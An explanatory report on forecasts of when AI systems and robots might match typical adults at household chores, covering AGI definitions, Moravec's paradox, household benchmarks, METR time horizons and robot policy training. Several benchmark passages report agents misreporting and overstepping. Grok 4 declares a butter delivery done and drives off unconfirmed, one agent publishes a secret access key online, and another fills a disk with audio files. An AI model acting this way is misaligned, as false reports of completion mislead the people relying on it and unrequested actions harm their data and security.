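# How Soon AI Could Match Human Competence at Everyday Tasks

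## What is being forecast, and the argument for a near date

A machine has everyday competence if it can do the ordinary physical and digital tasks of a household about as well and as dependably as a typical adult, in a home it has not seen before. These tasks include emptying a dishwasher, changing a bed, making lunch from whatever is in the fridge and disputing a wrong electricity bill. Forecasts of when machines will reach this level usually fall under the larger topic of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. The two targets overlap, but many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks.

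Some forecasters now expect robots to match people at housework within about five years, by the end of 2031. For most of the history of AI, this seemed a distant goal, and computers played good chess long before robots could handle the pieces well. The forecasters point to language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of writing about how homes and household objects work, and to robots that learn movements from recorded examples, much as language models learn from text.

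A date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI, because people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In March 2026 Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, both declared that AGI had arrived, according to a log in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. Two months earlier Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, had rejected a similar claim and called for clearer milestones.

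### Whose level, which tasks, how often

OpenAI's definition, which Planned Obsolescence quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans. Morris and colleagues (2023) compare systems with skilled adults. On their scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, a "competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" one at or above the 90th, and an "exceptional" one at or above the 99th. A competent cook on this scale is at least as good as the median person who can cook, which is a higher standard than the median adult.

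*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes a hypothetical company that invites you to try its new AI. The AI fails both tasks you set, and the company explains that the system is human-level and most people could not do those tasks either. A machine can match a person without being general, because no single person is general. For housework, the typical adult is the natural standard, because nobody needs a robot that irons better than 99% of people.

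Definitions also differ on whether a machine needs physical as well as cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires it to at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and measures both with the kinds of test battery that psychologists give to people. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes a different way of scoring the same abilities, concedes that a system could reach 95% and still lack motor control, touch and the ability to navigate. Morris and colleagues take a middle position, in which physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions focused on cognition, including one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, because "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude things like walking.

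Roboticists have tried to include physical ability from the start. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) lays out five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. Robots partway up the scale can handle many tasks but are not yet reliable on wholly new ones. The top level goes well beyond housework, since it includes self-awareness and an understanding of human social life. Everyday competence lies somewhere between the two and does not require an inner life.

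Dependability gets the least attention in these definitions, though it may matter most to a household. Suppose a robot empties the dishwasher correctly 19 times out of 20. With one load a day, it will make a mistake about every three weeks, and that mistake may leave broken glass on the kitchen floor. Whether the robot matches an adult depends on how bad its failures are and whether it notices them. A definition based only on whether the robot can empty a dishwasher leaves out both factors.

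### Does a mind need a body?

Alan D. Thompson, a consultant and newsletter writer who keeps a public percentage countdown to AGI, defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human. He says his definition is slightly stricter than usual because it includes acting on the physical world. He describes the median human as a 30-year-old woman in India who speaks two languages, can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but cannot build a house. The same page also gives a more demanding definition, a machine that understands the world as well as "any human, in practically every field". Machines should meet the median-human definition much earlier than this one.

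One of his readers objected that Stephen Hawking could barely move, yet nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Curing him would have left his mind as it was, and by the same reasoning, putting a language model into a robot makes the model more useful but no smarter.

Thompson gives three replies. Intelligence, on one common definition, includes dealing with new or trying situations, some of which are physical. Hawking had full use of his body for more than two decades before his illness took hold, and may have needed those years to become the physicist he was. The major IQ tests for people under 18 include handling blocks and other objects.

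If the subject is intelligence, the reply is weaker than the objection. Hawking's early years bear on how a mind might acquire its understanding of the world, but they leave open whether a machine could acquire it another way, for instance from the records of billions of people who had bodies. The blocks in a child's IQ test are there largely to pose a puzzle. But the reader's own argument grants that a body changes what a system is useful for, and a household forecast is about usefulness. A system without a working body cannot change the sheets, however intelligent it is. One can therefore agree with the reader about intelligence and with Thompson about the target without changing the rest of the forecast.

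### Tests with a kitchen in them

The best-known household test, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an average American home, find the ingredients for coffee and make a cup. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) traces the test to a 2010 item in the magazine Fast Company. Wozniak seems at first to have meant that robots would never be able to do this. According to Assembly Magazine, a manufacturing trade journal, he has also challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup.

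Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turned that open-ended remark into a specification. The robot starts outside the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to the householder, go in when invited, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. She may answer the robot's questions but may not help it physically.

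Somebody could program a machine for any one of these steps, but combining them is difficult because the robot must work out for itself which step comes next in an unfamiliar room. For comparison, the proposal's guess is that a 10-year-old who had spent a week watching and practising in various homes could pass in the vast majority of houses.

Foresight Institute argued in its proposal that hand-coding every skill for coffee would cost far more than building a coffee maker into the robot, so anyone who passed the test must have built general learning ability, which would carry over to other chores such as laundry. That was a fair inference about hand-coded robots. It is shakier for a robot that learns from recordings, because a company that wanted to pass could record coffee-making in thousands of kitchens and end up with a machine that makes coffee and little else. In IEEE Spectrum, the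 magazine of the electrical engineers' professional body, a roboticist gives a similar warning about laundry. He says basic folding happens to suit present techniques, so a robot that folds shirts does not prove that a robot can do anything, and he proposes a set of harder events for humanoids instead.

In the flat-pack furniture test, a robot sees the parts and printed instructions for an item such as an IKEA bookcase and has to assemble it. The setting matters less than in the coffee test, but the robot has to read a diagram, keep track of a long sequence of steps, and fit screws and dowels more precisely than making coffee requires.

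A similar test is part of one of the most-cited AGI forecasts. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), users of the forecasting platform predict a date. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on a play-money prediction market, lists the full criteria. A single unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation with judges who are trying to unmask it), score highly on a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-level programming problems, and have "general robotic capabilities". To meet the last requirement, the system must be able to autonomously and "satisfactorily assemble" a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when given suitable actuators and human-readable instructions.

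Under that wording, a laboratory robot could meet the condition without ever having worked in a home kitchen, so the resulting date is not necessarily a date for household robots. A single demonstration is enough, and the tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", not by a typical adult. A credible statement by the developers that their system could do all the tasks also settles the question. Metaculus also ran a less demanding question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which did not involve a robot and used tasks that a typical college-educated person finds easy, such as a maths exam and an old Atari game.

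Other questions are much closer to household tasks. One, which Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* copies from Metaculus, requires a robot to cook at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens that it did not see in training, with a failure rate of no more than 1%. A robot that cooked twenty dishes once in each of three kitchens would make sixty attempts, and a single failure would put it over the limit. Even then, a robot with a true failure rate of 2% would complete all sixty without a failure about three times in ten, so sixty dishes are barely enough to establish the claim. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* relies instead on independent reviews or case studies from real homes. A commenter there shows why independence matters by dismissing one company's impressive video because the company could have set up the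 tasks itself.

| Definition or test | Standard of comparison | Body? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | No | Scores on cognitive tests |
| Thompson | Median human | Yes | His own judgement of milestones |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Typical college-educated person | No | A demonstration, or the developers' word |
| "First general AI system", as in Manifold's copy | At least some humans | Yes, for a model car | One demonstration, or the developers' word |
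| Coffee test, as specified by Foresight Institute | A practised 10-year-old | Yes | Coffee served in a stranger's home |
| Cook question, as in Manifold's copy | A competent cook | Yes | Twenty dishes, three new kitchens, at most 1% failures |

Only the cook question includes a failure rate for physical work in unfamiliar homes, and it covers a single room. None of these tests measures everyday competence as a whole.

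### Moravec's paradox

The main historical reason to expect housework to be automated late is Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but have been harder for machines than formal reasoning. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

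His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, which gave natural selection time to refine these abilities. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. We find algebra harder than walking because we are bad at algebra, while sophisticated circuits handle the hard work of walking below our awareness. An engineer starting from nothing can't rely on those circuits and faces the true difficulty of each task.

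Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age alone cannot explain why it is hard for machines. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people do. The skill must also have been under strong selection for a long time, and seeing and moving fit that description better than almost anything else. In Erdil's view, evolution could refine the brain's design and the way it learns, but could not encode the skills themselves, because the genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's connections. On this account, people have a better learning algorithm for movement, but a machine with a worse one can make up the difference if it gets much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Language models did this for language, and the near-term forecast depends largely on whether robots can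 do it for movement.

Erdil also explains why chores look easy. We judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best people outperform ordinary ones, so we underestimate the skills that evolution has made nearly everyone good at. The best mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but nobody is ten times better than a typical adult at picking up a cup. Matching a typical adult in the kitchen is therefore much harder than it sounds.

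Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it comes from a skewed sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. Researchers find neither group interesting. Once those tasks are left out, the rest will be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, whether or not that pattern holds for tasks in general. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012. Robotics could improve in the same way, and he thinks the paradox gives people false comfort about that.

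His criticism succeeds against the paradox as a law. It is weaker against the narrower historical fact that housework has remained hard to automate for decades while chess and algebra have not, because establishing that fact doesn't require sampling all possible tasks. This history is a reason for caution about near dates, but it can't be used to estimate how much longer housework will remain hard to automate.

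### A few terms from robotics

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. It takes in camera images, the current joint angles and usually an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", then outputs a small movement or a short sequence of them. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats, typically many times before the cup reaches the sink. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but the ones that matter for this forecast are mostly learned from examples.

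*Teleoperation* means that a person steers the robot remotely, for instance with hand controllers or a second pair of arms that the robot copies. Companies use it to do work that the robot cannot yet do alone, and to record examples from which a policy can learn. A video of a teleoperated robot folding a towel can look just like a video of an autonomous one, but it shows only that the robot's hands are good enough for the task, not whether its policy is.

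*Full-task success* is the share of attempts in which the robot completed every part of the task. For example, clearing a table might have four goals: put the plate in the dishwasher, put the glass in the dishwasher, put the napkin in the bin, and wipe the table. If a robot tries five times and meets all four goals once, three goals three times, and two goals once, its full-task success is 20%, because it met every goal in only one of the five attempts.

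A *partial-credit score* is the average share of the goals that the robot met. Over the same five attempts, it met 15 of a possible 20 goals, or 75%. The partial-credit score can never be lower than the full-task success rate, because an incomplete attempt adds nothing to full-task success but may add to partial credit. The gap tends to widen as chores get longer. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, averages 90% partial credit on a ten-step chore but finishes the chore only about 35% of the time. Partial credit is useful to researchers because it shows progress that full-task success would miss, but a householder will care about full-task success.

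### The argument for a near date

Forecasters seldom spell out the whole chain of reasoning behind a near date for household robots. Put into steps, it runs like this.

1. **Models know what everyday tasks require.** Language models have taken in recipes, manuals, repair videos and endless complaints about badly loaded dishwashers. Asked how to clean up a broken jar of jam, a model can say to keep the child away first and not to use the good sponge.
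2. **That knowledge can steer a body.** Developers can train such a model further until it puts out movements, or let it choose the robot's movements directly. Either way, what the model knows about jam and glass has to reach the fingers in time to matter.
3. **Movement skill grows with data.** Robots have far fewer recorded movements to learn from than language models have sentences. The argument assumes that companies can collect or simulate enough, and that skill keeps improving as they do, including on objects and in homes that the recordings left out.
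4. **Hands and bodies suffice.** Robots that people can already build, or soon will, are strong, sensitive, safe and cheap enough for domestic work. If a person can do a chore through teleoperation, the hardware is adequate for that chore, though perhaps not at a price a family would pay.
5. **Reliability follows.** Once a robot manages a chore some of the time, practice and ordinary engineering will push failures down to a level that a household tolerates.
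6. **AI may speed up the rest.** AI systems that write software, run simulations and help design hardware could shorten whatever work remains.

A demonstration needs little of this. The robot must know what one task involves, connect that knowledge to its movements, and have a body able to carry them out. It needs enough data for that task, which its makers can gather in the room where they will film. It hardly needs to be reliable. A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and one success is enough for a video. Passing the coffee test once or building the model Ferrari requires little more, although the data matters more in a stranger's kitchen.

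For a household robot to work, the first five premises must all hold across many chores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assesses robots separately on reliability, speed, cost and the ability to transfer to new places and objects. A home robot can fail on any of these while doing well on the others. Even if each premise is likely, all five together may not be. If each had an 80% chance of coming true by the end of 2031, and the five were independent, the chance of all five would be about 33%. They are certainly not independent, since better data should improve reliability as well as skill, so the chance of all five would be higher with the same 80% odds for each.

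Unlike the other premises, faster AI research is not strictly required for either a demonstration or a household robot. It matters to the argument only because it might make the other steps take less time than their past pace suggests. It could help a great deal with software, but it is less clear that it would help with physical work that happens at ordinary speed, such as wearing out a robot hand to learn where it breaks.

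The argument for a near date looks weakest in its premise about reliability. The other premises mostly concern what a robot can do at all, and one good machine could confirm several of them in an afternoon, but reliability takes long use to establish. Narayanan's precedent is self-driving cars, which Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago. There was little reason to doubt that the technology would eventually work, yet the public is only now adjusting to its arrival. A defender of the near date can answer that a laundry robot's mistakes are much less likely to kill people than a car's, so homes might accept a robot much earlier in its development. That is plausible for laundry but less so for tasks that could seriously injure someone, such as carrying a pan of hot oil near a toddler.

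## What language models already know and can plan

The first premise of the argument for a near date is that models know what everyday tasks require. Any current language model can explain how to descale a kettle, but a robot needs to do more than recall instructions. Suppose someone tells it, "Tidy the kitchen, my mother's coming at six." It has to recognise what it is looking at, including that the pan in the sink is soaking and the letter on the counter isn't rubbish. It has to know the usual steps and put them in a workable order, such as taking the clean plates out of the dishwasher before loading it. If the bin bag splits, it has to notice and change its plan. Written questions are a good test of whether a model knows the usual steps, but noticing and replanning only come up once the work has started.

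### Separating the plan from the movement

Researchers usually put this knowledge into a robot by having a language model pick the next step, such as "pick up the sponge", and a separate policy turn that step into movements. Google researchers built an influential early version, SayCan, in 2022. For each skill in the robot's fixed set, the system multiplied the probability that the language model assigned to it as a sensible next step by a learned estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding at it from its current position. For a spill, the model might rate "find a sponge" at 0.5 and "find a vacuum cleaner" at 0.4. If there is no vacuum cleaner in sight, the estimated chance of finding one is close to zero, so the system chooses "find a sponge".

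SayCan's language model took in only text, so it had no direct way to tell that a step had failed. Later planners also take in camera images, so the same model can choose a step and check the result. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls the planner the orchestrator and the policy the executor. The robot maker Figure used an orchestrator with 7 billion parameters in its Helix system, which is far smaller than the best language models and so responds faster. Sharrock and colleagues infer that unloading a dishwasher or folding clothes did not yet require a better orchestrator, because the executor was holding the robots back. Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini specially for the orchestrator role, called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning".

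Developers don't have to split the job this way, and GPT-6 Astra has controlled robots' movements itself. But the split helps researchers test the first premise, because they can make the movements trivial and see how well the model plans.

### Chores in a simulated house

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on LongAct, a set of 300 household tasks in simulated homes. Each task has about nine goals and is phrased as an ordinary request. One request is for a study area with a laptop, pens and a cup of coffee on the bedroom desk and the lamp switched on. Picking up an object, opening a door or slicing a loaf takes a single command, and the simulator supplies the outline of each object and the distance to everything in view. The system still has to find things, remember where they are and keep working through a long task. A person typically needs more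 than 500 steps per task, and the AI systems often took more than 2,000.

The best system, built on GPT-5, scored 59% with partial credit and fully completed 16% of tasks. A human tester using a keyboard and mouse scored 92.9% and 66.7%. The tester could presumably do these chores at home, so failing a third of them suggests that the controls are awkward or the checklists too strict. The tester's 66.7% is therefore a fairer benchmark than a perfect score, and the GPT-5 system succeeded about a quarter as often.

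GPT-5's failures also seem to have been concentrated in some tasks. If its chance of meeting each of nine goals had been 59%, independently of the others, it would have finished fewer than 1% of the tasks.

These scores depended heavily on the software around the model, which engineers call a *harness*. Zhu and colleagues' harness, HoloMind, has the model break a request into goals and work out which must come first. It keeps a map of the objects seen so far, and a "critic" (the same kind of model in a different role) checks the work and can trigger a retry or a new plan. HoloMind raised the partial credit of Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open model, from 6.1% to 51.2%, and the share of tasks it finished from zero to 15%. Removing only the critic cut partial credit to 29.2% and raised the average number of object-handling steps from about 29 to 222.

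The model's knowledge of housework was the same throughout, so most of Qwen's gain came from better bookkeeping and checking. This suggests the date could be nearer, because the software around a model is much easier to improve than the model itself or a robot's hand. It also means that a bare model's low score is weak evidence about what the model could do with better software.

The systems still failed often with the full harness. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and it attributed 27.7% to planning, 26% to perception and memory, and 46.3% to execution. The execution failures were probably cases in which the system had a sensible sub-goal but issued the wrong commands, since gripping took only one command and couldn't fail through clumsiness. Performance also dropped substantially when the instructions were short and left details for the system to work out.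 The systems tended to revise a plan only after it had failed, although they could have looked around first. These weaknesses matter in a home, where people rarely give detailed instructions.

### Passing the butter

LongAct leaves out the other people in the house. Sharrock and colleagues included them in Butter-Bench, a test they ran for Andon Labs. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot with no arms and had to use it to deliver butter. Five tasks covered parts of the job: finding the packages by the door, working out which one held the butter (a paper bag with a snowflake and a note about refrigeration), finding the person who wanted it, waiting until that person had taken it, and planning a long route in stages of at most four metres. A sixth task combined most of these skills in one delivery. Each model had five attempts at each task.

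Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, succeeding in 40% of its attempts. Three people who steered the robot using the same set of tools averaged 95%, without being told the tasks or the layout in advance. Each model made only 30 attempts, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5, 12 successes to 9, could easily be luck, but the gap between the models and the people is too large to be explained that way.

Some of the models' worst results were on the social parts of the task. In one test, the person had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot was supposed to notice and ask where they had gone. Every model failed this test every time, while the human operators always succeeded. The models waited for confirmation that someone had taken the butter in only 10% of attempts, compared with 67% for the human operators. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and started docking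 at its charger six seconds later.

Any of these models could probably have explained that you should wait for someone to take the butter before leaving, but they did not apply that knowledge when nobody asked. Similarly, one model tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. The researchers point out that nobody can list every such limitation in advance for a more complicated robot.

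This kind of scoring can also be harsh. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, moved closer to check, lost track of where it was and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure, although they note that gathering more information when unsure is generally desirable.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for embodied reasoning does little for practical intelligence. That may be too strong, because the difference in scores may partly reflect model size. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had built the specialised model from Pro or from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it responds about as quickly as Flash.

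### How fast planning is improving

Both tests used models from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times their successful attempts. It then runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

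GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or about eight doublings in roughly three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) got the same result after enlarging its set of tasks and combining new and old estimates. The pace looks faster for recent models, with later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic putting the doubling time at roughly four months.

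The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early doublings reflected smaller gains in ability than later ones.

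This trend can't simply be applied to housework, for several reasons. If the same sixteen-hour horizon held in a kitchen, the planning problem would be solved, because almost every chore takes less time than that.

The success rate is the easiest to put numbers on. METR's curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β for the original tasks is about 0.6. With that value, the horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of the horizon at 50%, which matches what METR measured. At 99% it is about one two-hundredth, so 16 hours becomes roughly five minutes. This is only a rough guide, because METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure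 them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, so a long 99% horizon would come later by a number of doublings. Two hundredfold is between seven and eight doublings, or about two and a half years at four months each.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may consistently complete some tasks of that length and consistently fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A household robot with the same pattern could be dependable for laundry and useless for packing a suitcase. That would be a better product than one that did each chore properly half the time, provided the owner knew which chores to give it.

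METR's tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks, and homes with children are among the least structured workplaces. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter time horizons on real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

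METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds harder tasks that are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Although few chores need that kind of research judgement, the result is a reason not to assume that progress on tasks with a checkable answer carries over to everything else. METR also considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the task set it used before this update.

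A time horizon for robots handling objects would be especially useful for forecasting housework, but METR's 2025 comparison of domains did not include one. It mentioned a robotics benchmark, RLBench, only as a possible future project. The closest domain it covered was Tesla's self-driving software, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than that of language models. A hypothetical household robot with a one-minute horizon today would reach one hour in about two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but would take almost ten years if it doubled every 20 months. Nobody has measured which rate applies to housework.

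### Shopping, bookings, forms and bills

The same METR study covered one domain much closer to household tasks. In March 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Poor aim may explain part of the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, the main test of computer use with image input, had attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and the model had often picked the right target but missed it.

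Clicking has since become much less of a problem. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Some everyday digital tasks, such as reordering washing powder, are about that long. Others take an evening, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark from the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, is a better guide to those. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent may have to gather receipts from an email account and a bank website to claim expenses, deal with a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user when the records disagree.

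When the benchmark was released in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and earning 54.8% partial credit. The researchers found that agents were usually competent at individual actions but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. These weaknesses are much the same as those in LongAct and Butter-Bench, though this benchmark involves no robot.

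Longer tasks were harder, as METR's method would predict. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of even the tasks under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon for this kind of work must have been well below that. By then, METR had measured horizons of many hours for software.

Scores have risen quickly since June, though the size of the increase depends on which figures one accepts. The table uses results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and from Steel.dev, which tracks published scores.

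| Model | Source of the score | Fully completed | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Same listed settings |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
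| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's own harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not given | 72.6% | Offline subset of the August release |

Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, which may be why Claude Opus 5 has two such different results. Read cautiously, the results suggest that full completion rose from about 20% to between 30% and 45% within five months. Headlines can make the progress look greater because companies often quote partial credit, while Epoch AI charts full completion.

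Speed and cost are improving too. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in June, or around $350 per completed task. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports that its own agent costs $15.70 per attempt and fully completes 28.25% of tasks. That works out to about $56 per completed task, which is still expensive for everyday help such as filling in a form.

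None of this measures household administration directly. Personal services are only one of the benchmark's seven areas, and research, education and creative production make up more than 40% of the tasks. Many household errands are shorter and simpler, so a typical family would probably see a higher success rate. But the harmful mistakes would also matter at home. In one test an agent published a project online with a secret access key still in its files, and in another it filled the computer's disk with audio files after noticing that the disk was nearly full.

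Digital chores have an advantage over physical ones because a person can often check the result before it takes effect. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must choose a hotel suite and stop before the user enters any personal information. Someone could have an agent prepare all their payments and bookings this way and approve them in a couple of minutes. An agent could therefore be worth having at a success rate that would be too low for a robot carrying glasses.

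## Robot policies trained on demonstrations

Nobody can approve a robot's movements one by one, the way a person can approve a payment before it goes out. The policy controlling the robot has to get each movement right as it happens, for example while an arm is swinging a wet glass towards a shelf.

Most of the leading policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers make a VLA by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further on recorded robot movements. They hope that what the network has learned about glasses will shape how the robot handles one. The second premise of the argument for a near date requires this kind of transfer.

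### From a camera image to a movement

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built a VLA that many later studies start from. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain its design. Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink", it works like this:

1. The robot's two or three cameras each take a picture. The pictures go into the model along with the instruction and the current angle of every joint.
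2. A pretrained vision-language network with 3 billion parameters turns the pictures and words into a common internal code. It learned that code from internet data, so it can connect the word "cup" with a mug that appears in no robot recording.
3. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the *action expert*, uses that code and the joint angles to produce a chunk of 50 movements.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, at up to 50 movements a second, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

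At full speed, an action chunk covers one second. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google DeepMind VLA to a Unitree G1 humanoid, a chunk covers 1.6 seconds, and the robot finishes the whole chunk before the policy plans again. A glass falls from a worktop to the floor in under half a second, so it could land before the policy plans a response.

The G1's policy also relies on a separate controller for balance. The policy sets the angles of the arms and hands and the robot's speed and direction, and the controller works out how the legs must move. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and a reward signal indicates which ones worked.

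### How the action expert learns

The obvious way to train the action expert, penalising errors in predicting the demonstrator's next movement, fails when people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round a mug on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a path through the middle, which would send the robot into the mug.

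The π0 models use *flow matching* instead, a relative of the methods behind many image generators. The network learns to turn random numbers, a little at a time, into one of the movements that people actually made. Training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖², where A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

- o is the observation: the images, the instruction and the joint angles.
- A is the chunk of movements that the demonstrator made from that point.
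- ε is a chunk of random noise of the same size, with each number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. At 0 the mixture A^τ is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstrated chunk.
- v_θ is the network's output for that mixture and observation, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- A − ε is the correct output, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement.
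- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared errors across the chunk, and E averages them over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. L is the resulting loss.

Black and colleagues give the correct output as ε − A, but their rule for generating movements works only with the opposite sign, A − ε, as used here.

Suppose the robot has one joint and the chunk contains one movement, which was 0.8 in the demonstration. Training draws ε = −0.2 and τ = 0.5. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. If the network outputs 0.7, the loss for this example is 0.3² = 0.09, and training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to 1.0.

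When the robot is working, it has no demonstration to follow. The model starts from new random noise and takes ten steps, adding a tenth of the network's current output each time. With a well-trained network, a value that starts at −0.2 gets an output of 1.0 at every step and rises to 0.8, while a value that starts at 1.3 gets an output of −0.5 at every step and falls to 0.8.

The mug example shows why this helps. Let −1 mean going left and +1 going right, with equal numbers of demonstrations of each. A perfectly trained network that starts from 0.5 falls to about 0.35 over the first four steps, while either side is still possible, and then rises to 1. From −0.5 it ends at −1. Almost any starting value ends on one side or the other, so the arm goes round the mug.

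### When copying goes wrong

A policy trained this way copies skilled operators, who rarely fumble. If the robot grips a towel two centimetres from the corner, the fold comes out skewed, and the cameras show a towel in a state that never appeared in the demonstrations. The policy's next movement is little better than a guess, and a bad guess leaves the towel looking even less like those in the demonstrations. The robot can therefore drift well off course after an error that a person would correct without noticing.

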